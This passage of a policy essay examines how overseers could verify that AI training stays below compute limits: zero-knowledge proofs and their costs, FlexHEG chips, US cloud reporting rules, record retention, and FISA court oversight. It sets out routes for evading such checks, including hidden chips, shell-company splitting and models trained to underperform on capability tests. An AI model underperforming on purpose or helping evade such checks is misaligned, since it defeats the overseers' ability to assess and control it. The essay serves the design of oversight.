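The answer doesn't reveal the 7, because the random 4 masks it. Anyone could choose a challenge and an answer first, then calculate an opening number to fit them, so an outsider learns nothing from a record of the exchange. In the live exchange the opening number comes first, so a cheat can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of guessing the right challenge is negligible.

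To show that a digit is 0 or 1, the developer runs the proof for 0 alongside a similar proof for 1. The overseer sends one challenge, and the developer splits it into two parts that must add up to it, one for each proof. The developer can fake one proof by choosing its part in advance, but the other part then depends on the overseer's challenge, so the other proof must be genuine. The overseer cannot tell which proof is fake. In practice, the developer uses a fingerprint of its own opening numbers as the challenge, so that anybody can check the proof later. The developer cannot control what this fingerprint will be.

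This proves that the committed numbers add up to less than 100, but it doesn't show that 40, 30 and 17 are the true counts. If the numbers come from the chips' signed receipts, the overseer still has to trust the chips. To remove the need for that trust, the developer would have to prove that it carried out the whole training run as described. General proof systems can do this for any calculation. They turn the calculation into a long list of equations, commit to every intermediate value, and encode those values as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. The overseer makes a few such checks instead of repeating the calculation, but producing the proof takes the developer far more computation than the original calculation.

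### What the proofs cost

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) reports that the equations are often 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the original calculation. The table gives some times measured on different machines. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for the GPT-2 language models, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) timed its own method on larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025) give figures for zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on Meta's Llama-2 models. These models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

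| What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large reading 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| One use of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| One pass through Llama-2 with 13 billion weights | 986 seconds for commitments and 803 for the proof | *DiFR* |
| The main operations of a model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
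| One training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues, on the Kaizen system |

Checking the proofs is quick. The proof about the smaller Llama-2 model is only 183 kilobytes, and the overseer can check it in 2.4 seconds. Producing proofs is getting faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) proved a use of GPT-2 in 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware.

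Estimates of the time needed for long answers range from minutes to weeks. *DiFR* repeats a calculation that a 2,000-token answer from the larger Llama-2 model would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs, while *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkLLM needs less than 15 minutes for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. The longer estimate multiplies the time for one pass by 2,000, which is probably too pessimistic because a developer needs to commit to the weights only once, and a single pass over the finished answer can check every token in it.

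Sampling also reduces the computation these proofs need. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen layers of a model, and it extended the method to the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 in a single run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. But the checker sees some of the weights, and the guarantee depends on an assumption about how neural networks behave as well as on cryptography.

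Except for the last row of the table, these figures are for running a finished model. Training is much harder to prove because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, it takes a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the results of the last. Kaizen proves each step and, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), combines the proofs into one short proof. At 15 minutes a step, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years unless many machines shared the work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) reports training proofs that take under a second, but for batches of at most 50 examples.

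If proving a calculation costs 1,000 times as much as doing it, the proof for a frontier model's $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. The claim about 10^26 operations therefore cannot rest on a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run, at least for now. Proving that signed receipts add up to less than the limit would cost little, but the proof would depend on the chips having signed accurate receipts.

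Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving how a model performs instead. The auditor chooses a measure of performance and a passing range, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then proves how the committed model scored, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. The proof can show that a model performs well, treats two groups alike or refuses certain requests. It cannot verify the claim about operations, because a model that took 10^27 operations to train could pass just as easily.

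### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer sees the test after committing to the model. An overseer who wants to reuse the test would rather keep it hidden, because a developer who knew the questions could train its next model to pass. Petrie and colleagues describe how a FlexHEG device could run a test without showing the developer the test or the overseer the model. Both sides first verify that the device's security processor is running a program that will apply the test and release only a pass or a fail. The overseer then sends the test and the developer sends the model, each encrypted so that only the processor can read it. A prototype already exists on current hardware with built-in encryption.

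The developer cannot read the test, so its main protection is the limit on the test's output. A dishonest overseer could write a "test" that checks whether the model has more than 100 layers, and so learn about its design rather than its safety. One answer reveals very little, but the developer should limit how many tests the overseer can run and agree beforehand on what they may measure. The developer could also cheat, by training its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem, and checking for such training without exposing the developer's methods would be hard.

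### What every proof leaves out

Proofs about declared chips reveal nothing about undeclared ones, so a large run could take place on hidden chips while the declared chips kept producing accurate receipts. If a chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, about half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, it would complete almost 4 × 10^21 in 90 days. About 26,000 hidden chips could therefore finish a run of 10^26 operations in that time.

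The gap matters most when the overseer wants to confirm that a developer has not trained any model above the limit. Petrie and colleagues propose checking this by accounting for all the computing in a data centre. Receipts would show what each chip did, including when it was idle, and the total would have to match the data centre's capacity. This works only if the overseer already has a complete inventory of chips.

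A register of chips' owners and locations conflicts with the privacy that the proofs are supposed to provide. In David "davidad" Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG, each chip would enforce the rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues think this is not yet feasible, partly because nobody could trust the first devices without occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need the register. Chips could make the register less revealing by measuring their distance from a landmark without identifying themselves, then attesting only that they were in a permitted area. But the register would still list every owner, even if the proofs kept every training run secret.

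The statement may also be the wrong one to prove. A developer could train several smaller models, each below the limit, that work together as a single system. If the models exchange little data, there is no straightforward way to detect from the chips that they belong together. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers could report basic facts about every training run so that a regulator would notice many similar ones, though this would sacrifice some secrecy. A developer could also take models off the monitored chips and train them further or combine them elsewhere. And proof that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations becomes less reassuring as algorithms improve.

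The counting device may be faulty. If it missed one operation in three, a run of 130 units would produce a receipt for 87, and a zero-knowledge proof built on that receipt would still be valid. The proof would not reveal the fault, though an independent audit of the device might. Proof software can also have faults, such as a missing equation that lets it accept a false value.

### Where the trust goes

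The methods differ in what they reveal and in whom each side has to trust:

| Method | What the overseer learns | Whom the overseer must trust | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whatever the developer writes | The developer | The overseer, with one figure |
| Inspection | Most of what the inspector reads | The inspector, and the developer to show every record | The inspector, with nearly everything |
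| Signed receipts | That the total is below 100 | Whoever designs, makes and seals the counting device | The same people, not to add a hidden way to send data out |
| Sampled recomputation | The weights, code and data of the sampled segments | Whoever picks the sample and guards the fingerprints | The overseer, with a nearly finished model |
| Zero-knowledge proof about receipts | That the total is below 100 | The makers of the counting device and the authors of the proof software | The same people |
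| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole run | That the total is below 100 | The authors of the proof software, and sometimes whoever set up the system | The authors of the proof software |

Some proof systems need a setup step in which somebody calculates public values from a secret number, and anyone who kept the number could forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* generated these values locally, which is fine for an experiment. For real oversight, many parties could create the values together, so that a forger would need all of them to cooperate.

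Every method also requires someone to vouch for the inventory. A zero-knowledge proof cannot do this, but a treaty might give the job to inspectors from several countries.

### Whether cheap proofs invite more questions

Officials hesitate to demand information when it is expensive to collect and companies object to revealing it. Proofs that are cheap and reveal little would weaken both objections, so officials might ask for more of them. Each answer could be harmless on its own, but together the answers could reveal what a company wants to keep private. An overseer who is allowed to ask whether the total is below 100 might go on to ask whether it is below 50, then 75, then 88. Seven well-chosen questions are enough to find any whole number below 100. This could happen even though each proof leaks nothing beyond the statement it proves, because the overseer may be the one who chooses the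 statements.

Aarne and Petrie concede that FlexHEG could make some reporting requirements easier to impose, but argue that it would allow only "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance", because users would always know what they were proving and could refuse, for example if the demand was illegal. They add that a state intent on surveillance already has easy ways to do it. The 2024 FlexHEG report gives the example of a government that lets only licensed cloud providers buy powerful chips and makes those providers watch their customers.

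Users are protected by knowing what they are proving. An operator could not quietly widen its questions, because the user would see each new one and could publish it or challenge it in court. The right to refuse protects them less. Petrie and colleagues accept that a government could compel users to provide proofs, even though in almost all cases the device itself would not. Some FlexHEG configurations would also put pressure on users through the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions renewing a chip's licence only after auditors have received evidence about its use, and the 2024 report describes processors that would keep a model on its cluster until another party confirmed receiving certain information. A user who refused would lose the chips or the use of the model.

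The reply is therefore most convincing for chips that only verify, without licences or forced updates. Even then, a legislature could fine anyone who refused. It could also protect users by listing in the statute the exact statements officials may ask developers to prove, and by forbidding follow-up questions that narrow down an earlier answer.

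## What cloud providers report and how long it is kept

No chip yet produces signed receipts, so governments that want to know who is using large amounts of compute turn to cloud providers, which already keep customer records. How well those customers are protected depends on who can read the records and when they are deleted.

### Two American proposals from 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required companies that rent out servers to identify their foreign customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), hackers were renting American servers for attacks and then moving quickly to others, and foreign resellers might not track who their customers were. The rule would also have let the commerce secretary ban or set conditions on the accounts of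 customers in a country where many people used American servers for cyber attacks.

Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* lists what a provider would have had to collect, including the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and "means and source of payment", as well as the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which the customer used the account, with dates and times. Banks do not have to collect payment details or IP addresses when they identify their customers. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that foreign resellers would have needed their own written identification programmes. Providers would have had to keep customer records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

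The proposal covered only foreign customers, but providers would have had to check every customer to find out who was foreign. A provider that could not establish that a customer and all its owners were American would have had to collect everything on the list. Steptoe expected providers to apply most or all of the checks to every customer, which would have created files on Americans too.

The same proposal would also have required a provider to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyber attacks. The report would have included at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

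In September 2024 the bureau proposed a separate rule for AI developers and owners of large computing clusters, including the biggest cloud providers. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required them to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any cluster with fast internal links that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds.

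Each quarter, those few companies would have notified the bureau of their plans for the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The questions "must address, but may not be limited to" how the company protected its training runs and model weights, and what it found when it tested its models for dangerous abilities. The answers would have been valuable to thieves, because they would have described how the leading AI companies guard their models. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it, but the proposed rule set no date for deleting it.

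Neither proposal took effect. The September rule lost its basis when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order. A later presidential document on govinfo records that revocation but does not mention one for the 2021 order behind the customer-identification rule. The bureau could presumably revive that rule, though it does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2024, the bureau had also sent AI companies a mandatory survey on the same subjects as the September rule. Revoking the order did not by itself delete their answers.

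### The remote-access rules of November 2026

For years the bureau advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau license remote access and punish violations, much as it does for physical exports. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* (2026). If it became law, the bureau would then have to decide which records to demand.

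The bureau issued an interim rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule, in force since 19 November, covers exporters who know that their chips will go to a data centre serving companies from China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. They need a licence if the data centre will supply those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal power to impose all of the rule, because it had previously supported the Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority from Congress.

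Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 750 of them would need more than eight years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model on the capacity they rent.

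An exporter must obtain and keep information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough of this information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when a permitted customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Data centres may therefore have to ask about their customers' customers.

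The rule also requires monthly reports when American companies receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence. WilmerHale interprets the rule as requiring the supplier to report, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will also make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

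| Rule | What it records | How long | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Name, address, email, phone, payment details, IP addresses and times of access; for some AI training, that the run exists | At least two years after the account closes or was last used | The provider; Commerce receives the reports on AI training |
| September 2024 proposal | Large training runs and clusters, then answers about security, model weights and safety tests | No limit stated | Commerce, and others if the president permits |
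| November 2026 customer checks | The data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them | Five years, under the general export rules | The data centre, the exporter, and Commerce on request |
| November 2026 monthly reports | The companies involved and their parents, destination, other users, product, computing power, quantity and date | Five years for the company's copy | The reporting company and Commerce |

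### The least a threshold rule needs

The January 2024 proposal used IP addresses and payment details to trace hackers who move from one server to another. A rule about large-scale computing needs much less information. If a provider must report any customer that uses more than 10^26 operations in a year, the provider only needs to know who ultimately owns the customer and how much compute the customer has used. For chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second, the limit is about 56 million chip-hours, and the provider already counts chip-hours for billing.

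Most customers would never come close to the limit. A small company that rents eight chips for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, or about 0.01% of it. The rule could therefore require no new records on customers below 1% of the limit, which is about 560,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.1 million at $2 an hour. Above 1%, the provider would verify the customer's ownership and keep monthly totals, but report only customers who passed the full limit. Someone could still evade the limit by dividing the work among more than 100 seemingly unrelated companies, but each would have to spend about a million dollars without attracting attention.

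Chip-hours do not show whether a customer was training a model or running one. A company with a popular chatbot might pass the limit every year without training anything, and would still be reported to the government. The provider could ask each large customer what it was doing, but the answers would add sensitive information to the record, and customers could lie.

The November 2026 rule depends on who the customers are, so it requires different information. An exporter has to know whether the restricted customers together receive more than 12 million units. An independent auditor could read the data centre's customer list and certify the answer without showing the exporter the list, which matters if the exporter also rents out computing and competes with the data centre. But an exporter penalised only for asking for too little information will probably want the list.

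American banks have the same incentive to over-report. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any transaction they find suspicious, and regulators punish missed reports much more often than unnecessary ones. In the 2023 financial year, financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Officials set the $10,000 threshold in the 1970s and never adjusted it for inflation. If they had, it would now be more than $70,000.

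As chips improve, a fixed compute threshold can drift in the same way. The new rule's 12 million units already amount to about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which came out two years after the H100. An expiry date would force officials to review the threshold, though better algorithms may be a reason to leave it unchanged.

### Who holds the records, and under what name

If providers keep the records, an official has to ask for them, which leaves evidence of the request and gives the provider a chance to object. A thief who breaks into one provider gets only the records of that provider's customers. However, nobody can add up what a customer rented from five companies. A government database makes that total easy to calculate, but it also gives one insider or intruder access to everything.

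The US Office of Personnel Management kept such a collection. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Officials linked the hackers to China. The agency warned that anyone it had checked since 2000 was probably affected, so the stolen files were up to 15 years old.

An insider can leak confidential reports, as happened with the bank reports. Natalie Edwards, an official at the Treasury bureau that collects them, gave thousands of confidential documents to a journalist and went to prison for it. In 2020, news organisations published an investigation based on more than 2,100 of the reports, some of which covered transactions from 1999. The reports' secrecy had hidden from the public that banks continued to move money for customers they suspected, and the leak revealed it.

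Keeping records with the provider protects customers less than it appears to unless a statute limits when officials may ask for them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. Officials can also use secret court orders, so the customer never learns that they asked.

Pseudonyms offer a way to add up a customer's use across providers without a central list of names:

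1. Each provider verifies who ultimately owns a customer and looks up the owner's company registration number.
2. A sealed device combines that number with a secret key and produces a code. Every provider's device holds the same key, so the same owner gets the same code everywhere.
3. Each month the providers send the codes and compute totals to a clearing house, which adds them up.
4. If a code passes the limit, the clearing house asks the providers to identify the owner.

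If the codes were made without a secret key, anyone could compute the code of every registered company within minutes and look for matches. The key should be stored apart from the clearing house's files, so that someone who steals only the files cannot work out the names this way.

In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a similar separation. It allowed a French agency to match internet addresses with names to enforce copyright, provided that telecoms companies kept the different kinds of data separate enough that nobody could combine them into a profile. Pseudonyms do little to hide the largest customers, though. If the customer behind a code used 50,000 chips last month, anyone who follows the industry could guess which handful of companies it might be.

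A purpose limit restricts what officials may do with the data. A strong one would list the permitted uses in a statute, make officials record the reason for each search, and bar courts from admitting evidence that officials obtained for other reasons. The purpose in the September 2024 proposal was to assess the defence industry, which is so broad that it could justify almost any question about AI. Legislators can also widen a narrow purpose. Congress passed the bank-reporting law in 1970 to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and in 2001 the Patriot Act added intelligence work against terrorism.

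### How long to keep it

A provider that creates 1,000 records a day and deletes them after two years holds 730,000 records that a thief could steal. If it deletes them after 30 days, it holds 30,000, about 4% as many.

Under the January 2024 proposal, providers would have held more identity records, because the two-year retention period began only when the customer closed or last used the account. If 1,000 customers opened accounts each day and kept them for three years, the provider would keep each record for five years and hold 1,825,000 records at once.

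Early deletion helps most against a thief who gets in once, copies the files and leaves. An intruder who stays for 180 days also collects the 180,000 new records created in that time. He would take 210,000 records under the 30-day rule and 910,000 under the two-year rule, so the shorter period would reduce the number of stolen records by a factor of about four, compared with 24 for a single theft. Regular customers appear in every month's records, so deletion hides only their earlier activity and the customers who have left. The provider would also have to erase backup copies, and any agency that had received the records would need its own deletion date.

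The 30-day limit would make a threshold rule easy to evade. A developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into 12 stages of 10^25, do one stage a month through a different shell company each time, and copy the partly trained model from one provider to the next. An investigator with 30 days of records would see only one or two stages, nowhere near the threshold. Even without evasion, a frontier run can take three months, so the provider would delete the first month's records before the run finished.

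A provider can reduce this problem by keeping totals longer than details. If the 1,000 records a day come from 1,000 customers, it could keep the daily records for 30 days and one monthly total per customer for two years. That comes to 54,000 records, about 7% of the original 730,000. An overseer could then see how much compute a customer had used over the whole period. But totals do not show that 12 companies belong to the same person. Investigators usually discover this from a shared bank account or IP address, which the provider would have deleted.

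A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to keep data on everyone's calls and locations for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck it down because it covered people with no connection to crime, let officials see the data without prior approval from a court or independent body, and gave no objective basis for how long data was kept. Germany later required companies to keep everyone's call data for only ten weeks and location data for four. The court rejected that rule too in 2022, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about a person's private life.

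The court has allowed exceptions. In 2020 it accepted that a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security could order general retention for a limited time, as long as a court or independent body could review the order. It also accepted general retention of people's basic identity data, and orders that make companies preserve data they already hold on suspects. By analogy, a cloud rule that required ownership records would be easier to defend than one that required daily logs of everyone's use. The analogy is limited because most large cloud customers are companies, and their chip-hours reveal little about anyone's private life.

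The evidence on what investigators lose is mixed. In the European Commission's 2011 review of the directive, figures from nine countries showed that about 70% of the data authorities requested was at most three months old, and about 90% was at most six months old. Police argued that the older data mattered most in the gravest cases. Germany's constitutional court struck down an earlier retention law in 2010. Researchers at the country's Max Planck Institute for criminal law compared crime statistics after the ruling and found no sign that police were solving fewer crimes. However, national clearance rates could miss the loss of a few important investigations.

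The American bank reports offer some evidence for keeping records longer. IRS criminal investigators say that in more than 80% of their recent cases, a financial institution had filed a report related to the main suspect. The reports may not have been decisive, since institutions file about 25 million a year, many on ordinary businesses that handle cash. But investigators who follow money through shell companies often need to connect transactions made years apart, and investigators of hidden AI training might need to do the same with computing records.

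Preservation orders would let an overseer keep data on particular customers for longer without keeping everybody's. If a customer's monthly total looked odd, an official could ask a judge to make the provider stop deleting that customer's records. This works while training is still going on, but if the suspicion arises only after a dangerous model appears, the provider may already have deleted the earliest payment and access records.

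## Lessons from the oversight of secret surveillance

A judge who approves preservation orders can protect cloud customers only if she knows what officials are doing with the records. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after Senate investigators documented decades of government spying on political activists. Its judges have supervised secret government demands for data since then. Any law on cloud records would probably borrow from that experience.

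### How the court works

The Chief Justice chooses the eleven members of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from among serving federal judges. To wiretap one person, government lawyers first send the court a proposed application, which its staff lawyers read and question. A single judge, who normally hears only from the government, then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account in question. If she approves the wiretap, she can order a company to help and to keep the order secret. Her reasoning is usually classified.

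An ordinary search warrant also starts with a one-sided request, but the suspect usually learns of the search and can challenge the evidence in court. Targets of intelligence surveillance rarely get that chance. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, shows that the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it meant to use evidence from such surveillance. None of the notices from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages from American companies, even though it had about 350,000 targets in 2025. Once a year, the court reviews the kinds of intelligence the agencies want under Section 702 and their rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data, but it does not approve each target.

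The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of about 33,900 wiretap and search applications between 1979 and 2012, or 0.03%, according to the government's reports to Congress. Critics called the court a rubber stamp, but those reports counted only final applications, after government lawyers had dropped or rewritten the ones that judges disliked. The Justice Department still counts this way, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now counts proposed applications. In 2017 it counted 1,614, and the judges modified or refused 29% of them: they modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 entirely.

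Judges can only challenge what they are shown. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. He then sampled 25 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them. The department later said that very few of these errors mattered to the outcome, but nobody in the courtroom had a reason to look for them.

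### The phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the court for orders to obtain "any tangible things", such as hotel or shop records. From 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised investigation.

In May 2006 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court secretly accepted that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation, covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. These showed who called whom, when and for how long. The NSA had been collecting them since 2001 on the president's authority alone. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching everybody's calls. Judges renewed the orders about every 90 days, but none of them wrote a full explanation of this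 interpretation until August 2013.

The judges limited how analysts could use the records. Analysts could start only from a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism, and could then follow its contacts up to three steps away. If each number was in touch with 75 others, three steps could reach more than 420,000 numbers. In January 2009 the government admitted to the court that it had been breaking the rule about starting numbers. A system had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the test. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the NSA seek approval for each search, but he let the collection continue.

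Some members of Congress knew of the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act but could not describe it publicly. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned when they learned of it. On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published an order that Edward Snowden had leaked. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records daily for three months and to tell nobody.

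The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that Congress had created on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, then examined the programme. In January 2014 three members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the statute's requirement that records be relevant would limit nothing if every call counted as relevant. The statute also did not let the government order companies to hand over records that did not yet exist, and it gave the records to the FBI rather than the NSA. The three found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The other two members thought that the programme was legal.

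In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York also held that Section 215 did not allow bulk collection, which more than a dozen surveillance court judges had approved. The appeals court heard from both sides and published its opinion. A month later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which required each request to name something specific, such as a phone number. The Act also provided for outside advocates in the surveillance court, publication of that court's important opinions, yearly statistics and looser gag orders. A law on cloud records could include all of these provisions.

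### Publishing how officials read the law

The interpretation of Section 215 that allowed bulk collection of phone records lasted seven years in secret and about two more after it became public. This is the best evidence that publishing legal interpretations is an effective check on them, though this one was leaked rather than officially published.

In 2024 Congress gave officials 180 days to review any significant ruling of the court for release. They met the deadline in 2025, releasing three sets of rulings after 164, 178 and 180 days, according to ODNI's dates. In one ruling, the court refused an FBI wiretap for lack of probable cause. In another, it rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, then approved a corrected plan seven weeks later, after the NSA and CIA had added a stricter standard for Americans' information to their rules.

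The next important ruling, of 17 March 2026, was more embarrassing. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that the court objected to filters analysts had used to reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The deadline for publishing the ruling passed on 13 September. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff protested in October, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* noted on 4 December that the order was still unpublished. The agencies lost nothing by missing the deadline, because the same ruling had already approved another year of collection.

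Secrecy also shaped the debate in 2024, when Congress expanded the range of companies that Section 702 can compel. The surveillance court had ruled that one company did not meet the law's definition of a communications provider. The published rulings hid the company's business, but *The New York Times* reported that the dispute was about data centres. Congress then added to that definition "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that transmits or stores communications, or that may be used to do so. It exempted businesses that are mainly hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Critics pointed out that the wording could still cover an office landlord or a repair firm. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which favours the law, the Justice Department says it applies the wording only to the kind of service that the ruling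 had excluded. A later administration could drop that promise and rely on the text, which ODNI's April 2026 report quotes unchanged.

Cloud rules contain terms that are equally open to interpretation. The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends partly on who "indirectly" controls a customer, and a threshold rule would depend on what counts as training. A deadline for publishing the government's interpretations is too weak by itself. The law could instead forbid the bureau to penalise a company under any interpretation it had not published, so officials would have to publish an interpretation before enforcing it.

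### An opponent who can appeal

In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups. A person has standing, the right to bring a case, only if the law recognises an injury to them. The challengers lacked standing because they could not prove that the government had collected their messages. The government kept the proof secret, so almost nobody could have obtained it.

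Companies that received orders knew about them but had little reason to challenge them. No phone company had challenged the bulk orders by August 2013. Yahoo did contest an earlier version of Section 702 in 2007, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost on appeal in 2008, and the public did not learn which company had fought the case until 2013.

The 2015 Act required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advocates, called amici. In a case that raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one or explain why doing so would be inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish the amici's names and the number of times judges declined to appoint one.

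The amici have had some effect. In a case about using Section 702 to vet people who want to enter the United States, an amicus warned that the checks could expose the identities of Americans. The Volokh Conspiracy traces limits the agencies now work under to that warning, and argues that the limits are excessive. But an amicus advises the judge, has no client, and cannot appeal a decision, though the judge may refer a question to a higher court. Routine wiretap applications usually have no amicus, so the reform might not have exposed the errors in the Page applications.

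A cloud law should therefore give its advocate the right to see the agency's file and to appeal. It should also let customers sue, because a provider that needs export licences will hesitate to challenge the agency that grants them. The 2018 export-control law is a poor basis for such a law, since it exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of agencies. A company could still argue in court that a rule was unconstitutional or exceeded the statute.

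### Counting the right thing

While the phone programme was secret, the Justice Department published the number of its requests for business records. It reported 212 applications for 2012, but this count did not reveal that a few of them covered records of almost every call in the country.

Later reports count the data collected as well as the orders and targets. ODNI recorded only three business-records orders in 2025, aimed at three targets, but the data they returned contained 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers. In 2018 the narrower phone programme that replaced bulk collection had 11 targets and produced about 434 million call records. Counts like this helped critics question the programme before the NSA suspended it in 2019.

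The surveillance court's declassified opinions describe improper FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans' messages. According to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026), these included searches for people connected with racial-justice protests and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One opinion also describes a search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Press reports in 2023 put the total number of improper searches in that opinion at more than 278,000.

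ODNI's published figures for the FBI begin in 2021, when the FBI used close to three million search terms linked to Americans. The number fell to about 5,500 in 2024, then rose to about 7,400 in 2025. Publication probably explains only part of the fall, because the FBI had already changed its software so that searches no longer included Section 702 data by default. The oversight board's staff also worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches.

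Officials say that the remaining searches follow the rules about 98.5 to 99% of the time. At 98.5%, roughly 110 of the 7,400 would have broken them. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that staff did not log the filter searches that the court objected to in March 2026, so auditors could not review them and ODNI could not count them. A compliance rate calculated from logged searches does not cover these. The Justice Department has since decided that using the FBI's filter counts as a search, and the FBI now records it.

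For cloud records, the useful figure would be the number of customers whose files officials had read, since one demand could cover every customer of a provider. The agency shouldn't be the only one counting. If the records stay with providers, each provider can log the requests it receives, and an auditor can compare the provider's total with the agency's. This check would miss searches of copies that the agency already held, and the FBI's uncounted searches were of this kind.

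### Gag orders that end

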